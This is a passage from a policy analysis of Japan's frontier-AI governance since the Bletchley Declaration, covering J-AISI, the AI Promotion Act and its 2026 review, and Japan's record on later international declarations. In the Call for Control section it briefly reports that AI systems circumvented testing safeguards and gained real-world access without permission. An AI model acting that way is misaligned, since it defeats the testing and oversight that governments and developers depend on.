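Critics usually complain that J-AISI is small and can only advise. One reply is that Japan develops few frontier models, so it needs less testing capacity than the United States or Britain. This is a fair defence on external evaluation, which the statement limits to models developed at home. It is less convincing on public capability, since Britain built a much larger institute that tests American models. Takaichi's instruction to match Britain's staffing suggests that her government does not accept the defence.

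However, more staff would not guarantee earlier access. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without submitting it to the British institute, the first time it had bypassed the institute. J-AISI would also depend on developers' goodwill. Japan's existing AI law allows the government only to investigate and to give guidance and advice, according to *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026).

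## Japan's AI law and its stance on later declarations

When Japan endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, it had no law specifically about AI. The law it passed in 2025 has no penalties and does not require anyone to test a model. In July 2026, Prime Minister Takaichi promised to review the law so that the government could evaluate the most capable models. Japan endorsed most of the international texts that followed Bletchley, but it was not among the first countries to back the one that called for mandatory testing.

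### From guidelines to legislation

Japan's first policy to cover frontier AI after the summit was voluntary. In April 2024 the economy and internal affairs ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business, which merged three earlier sets of guidance. The guidelines are for companies that develop AI, supply services based on it or use it in their work. They set out ten principles, including safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, and come with checklists for applying them.

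For the most advanced systems, the guidelines refer companies to the Hiroshima principles and developers to the Hiroshima code. Developers face no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

In August 2024 the government opened a study group on whether Japan needed AI legislation. Kishida asked it to reconcile safety with innovation, keep the rules flexible enough for a fast-changing technology, follow international guidance, and consider how the government itself should buy and use AI. In its interim report of February 2025, the group favoured relying on existing laws and voluntary action by companies, with new regulation only where these fell short. It also recommended a law to give the government a central body for AI policy and a basis for gathering information.

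### What the AI Promotion Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it came fully into force that September. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must:

- run an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister
- draw up an AI Basic Plan
- issue guidelines in line with international norms
- study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies and others guidance or advice in response

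Companies have a duty to cooperate with the government's measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. It does not require licences, incident reports or model testing before or after release. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud or break into a computer is still liable under other laws, but those laws deal with the person who causes the harm and give officials no general right to examine the model.

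The Act also does not distinguish frontier models from other AI systems. The dangers it mentions are criminal use, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. Criminal use could cover a cyberattack planned with AI, but the Act does not mention loss of control.

The cabinet approved the first AI Basic Plan in December 2025. Its four broad aims are to get more people and organisations using AI, strengthen Japanese development, make AI more trustworthy, and adapt society to working with it. The plan's stated ambition is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Its most concrete step on frontier safety was a promise to expand J-AISI.

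### The 2026 revision

The government drafted a second plan in June 2026, only six months after the first. In the draft, it responded to AI-enabled cyberattacks and promised to work more closely with foreign agencies and developers.

On 10 July the AI Strategic Headquarters settled the draft. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi said high-performance AI could help solve the country's problems but also brought new risks, such as misuse in cyberattacks. She promised to strengthen J-AISI and to review the AI Promotion Act and related rules so that the government could evaluate such models. Most of her speech was about investment, particularly in robotics and AI for specific industries.

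The Act requires the cabinet to approve the plan after the headquarters' decision. Takaichi's statement covers only the draft, so it does not establish that the cabinet adopted the plan. But every cabinet minister is a member of the headquarters, so a later refusal would be surprising.

The review of the Act could matter more than the plan. Nihon Jiji Shimbun has reported that a government working group is considering, in a draft, a duty to ensure the safety of high-performance AI, along with orders backed by penalties. If parliament passed such measures, Japan would be able to compel a frontier developer to act for the first time. The measures would also go beyond the Bletchley Declaration.

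Meanwhile the government has been working to defend likely targets. On 6 November ministers discussed an emergency cybersecurity package, and that morning the cabinet released about ¥10 billion from reserve funds for the most urgent parts. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Takaichi wanted operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks within hours if possible, and the same day at the latest, because attacks move so quickly in the age of AI. She also asked ministers to study a system for detecting suspicious traffic to private companies.

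The package is part of a risk-based policy in the declaration's sense, although it does not make models safer, because cybersecurity was one of the dangers that most worried the governments at Bletchley. It also suits a country that imports most of its frontier AI, because better defences work against any attacker, including one using an open-weight model that no government can recall.

### Is a light approach enough?

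Japan's approach fits easily within the wording of the declaration, which leaves countries much room to choose their own policies. Japan has guidelines that refer to the Hiroshima code, a law that requires the government to follow international norms, and an institute that studies evaluation. A practical argument for guidance is that ministries can update it in months when a new kind of system appears. Another is that a country with a small market for frontier models might get foreign developers' products later if it threatened them with fines.

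The argument against Japan's approach is that it left the safety of frontier AI to the companies that build it. Under current law, a developer can release a dangerous model in Japan without showing it to anyone. Officials could investigate afterwards and offer advice. That may work well with large Japanese companies, which have long-standing relationships with ministries, but it is weaker against a foreign company without such ties or an anonymous group that strips the safeguards from an open-weight model.

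Both arguments are right about different parts of the text. A law without penalties can still follow the declaration. But the declaration calls for policies "to ensure safety", and a government that cannot examine a model has little basis for saying that its policy does so. Takaichi wants to change the law so that the government can evaluate high-performance AI, which suggests that her government sees this gap.

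### From Seoul to New Delhi

Japan's record on the main international texts since Bletchley is as follows:

| Text | Date | Did Japan endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Yes |
| Paris AI Action Summit statement | February 2025 | Yes |
| Council of Europe AI convention | February 2025 | Signed |
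| New Delhi declaration | February 2026 | Yes |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | September 2026 | Not by 22 September |
| Paris Call | 9 November 2026 | Probably |

The Seoul texts stayed closest to Bletchley. Kishida presented the summit as a complement to the Hiroshima AI Process, but an annex to the leaders' declaration, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), builds directly on the safety testing statement. The annex prepared the way for the network of institutes that J-AISI joined.

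The ministers' statement, which a wider group of countries endorsed the next day, was more ambitious. The ministers wanted to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless mitigated. Their examples included models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. They intended to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris statement of February 2025 set no such thresholds, and endorsing it required Japan to do almost nothing new on frontier AI. In the text distributed by CNW (2025), a Canadian news release service, the countries praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the "voluntary commitments launched there". They also promised to keep addressing risks to information integrity and working on transparency.

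Japan endorsed the statement along with China, France and India. Its choice was nevertheless of some diplomatic interest because Britain and the United States, J-AISI's two main models, both declined, so Japan was evidently not just following Washington. The British government cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

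Japan and Canada signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law at a ceremony connected with the Paris summit, according to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general. The Council describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Japan had taken part in the negotiations as a non-member.

The treaty is legally stronger than anything the AI summits have produced, although it does not bind a country that has signed it until that country ratifies it. It also has a different aim, which is to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. This corresponds to the declaration's opening paragraphs, but the treaty does little for the testing of models that could help someone build a weapon.

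The declaration issued at New Delhi in February 2026 moved further from frontier risks. Japan endorsed it along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations. It was mainly about giving more people access to AI and its economic benefits, and its measures on trustworthy AI were voluntary. Japan was continuing the cooperation that governments had promised at Bletchley, but on a rather different subject.

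### The Call for Control

Frontier safety returned to the centre of diplomacy in September 2026. A group of leaders published a short text, available as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), after AI systems had circumvented testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. The leaders had three demands:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
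2. Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The first demand is the clearest advance on the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments spoke of a responsibility to test models and encouraged developers to be open about their testing. The third revives the Seoul ministers' idea of thresholds and adds an institution to act on them.

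*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission among the call's supporters on 22 September, and listed Japan, the United States, China, Britain, France and India among those missing. Several of Japan's partners supported the call, including Germany, Kenya, Norway and the Netherlands, which all appear in the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025).

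Staying out did not breach anything Japan had endorsed, since neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the safety testing statement calls for compulsory tests or a new international body. But Japan's absence shows how far the more ambitious governments had moved beyond the position it accepted in 2023. Japan was then part of the smaller group that made the more specific agreement on testing. In September 2026, Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore, all members of that group, went further without Japan.

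Japan continued to work on frontier AI risks through the G7, the forum it prefers. On 20 October, G7 digital ministers met online to discuss AI security and the protection of young people. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that the meeting produced a chair's statement on frontier AI safety, with a high-level group of specialists as one option for further work.

### The Paris Call

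France convened another meeting on 9 November 2026, and Takaichi joined online. Jiji Press (2026), in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, reported that she named use in cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers of the most advanced AI. She argued that countries had to cooperate because the effects cross borders, and that they needed to discuss how to encourage innovation while dealing with the risks.

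Takaichi spoke directly about the risks that the British government had called the Bletchley Park summit to address. This was a marked change from the summit itself, where Kishida's reported remarks were about the Hiroshima AI Process and Komori's were about translation.

Accounts differ on whether Japan also endorsed the Paris Call, the meeting's declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the same six a day later. On 11 November the German-language site Sumikai published *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026). According to its headline, Takaichi called for more AI safety but did not agree to international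 rules.

The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, has a longer list of nine, which adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

The Dutch list is probably the later and better one. According to the Canadian page, the text was open to new endorsements and "is being updated". The Canadian text also seems to be an earlier version. Its list of urgent priorities omits verification, which appears in both the Dutch text and the host's publication, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

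Japan's endorsement is likely but not certain. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that appears on the Canadian list, and dates every endorsement to 9 November, including the three missing from the Canadian list. Jiji Press mentions neither an endorsement nor a refusal.

If Japan did endorse the Paris Call, it took on its most detailed commitments on frontier AI so far, though these too are voluntary. The endorsing governments and companies promise to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository. J-AISI could contribute its October tests of attack code immediately.

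Other parts of the text would require more of Japan. They commit supporters to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, "under the oversight of those authorities" and with independent evaluation. Under the AI Promotion Act, Japanese officials can advise a developer but cannot order it to comply. Japan could not offer much oversight unless the review of the Act changed this.

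Governments also promise secure channels for whistleblowers who report systemic risks. Japan has a whistleblower law, but it protects only reports of conduct that carries criminal or administrative penalties under other laws. Since the AI Promotion Act has no penalties, an employee who warned officials about a dangerous but lawful model might not be protected.

The Paris Call's main promises for developers are to disclose what their models can do and to install mechanisms for shutting them down. It supports independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which falls short of the mandatory testing in the Call for Control. Stanciuc reported that the Paris Call contained no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considered it weak. Its supporters credit the Call for Control and other earlier efforts with helping to lay the groundwork for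 cooperation. They list the Hiroshima process first among these efforts, which may have made the text easier for Japan to accept.

### A summit in Japan

Takaichi also told the Paris meeting that Japan hoped to host an AI summit soon. She linked the plan to a free and open Indo-Pacific, a long-standing theme of Japanese foreign policy. In July she had instructed Kimi Onoda, the minister in charge of AI policy, to arrange an early date for the summit with other governments.

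As host, Japan would have much more influence over the agenda than it had at Bletchley Park. It could return to the unfinished work on thresholds or ask governments to share results from testing. It could equally focus the summit on robots and investment, which took up most of Takaichi's July speech.
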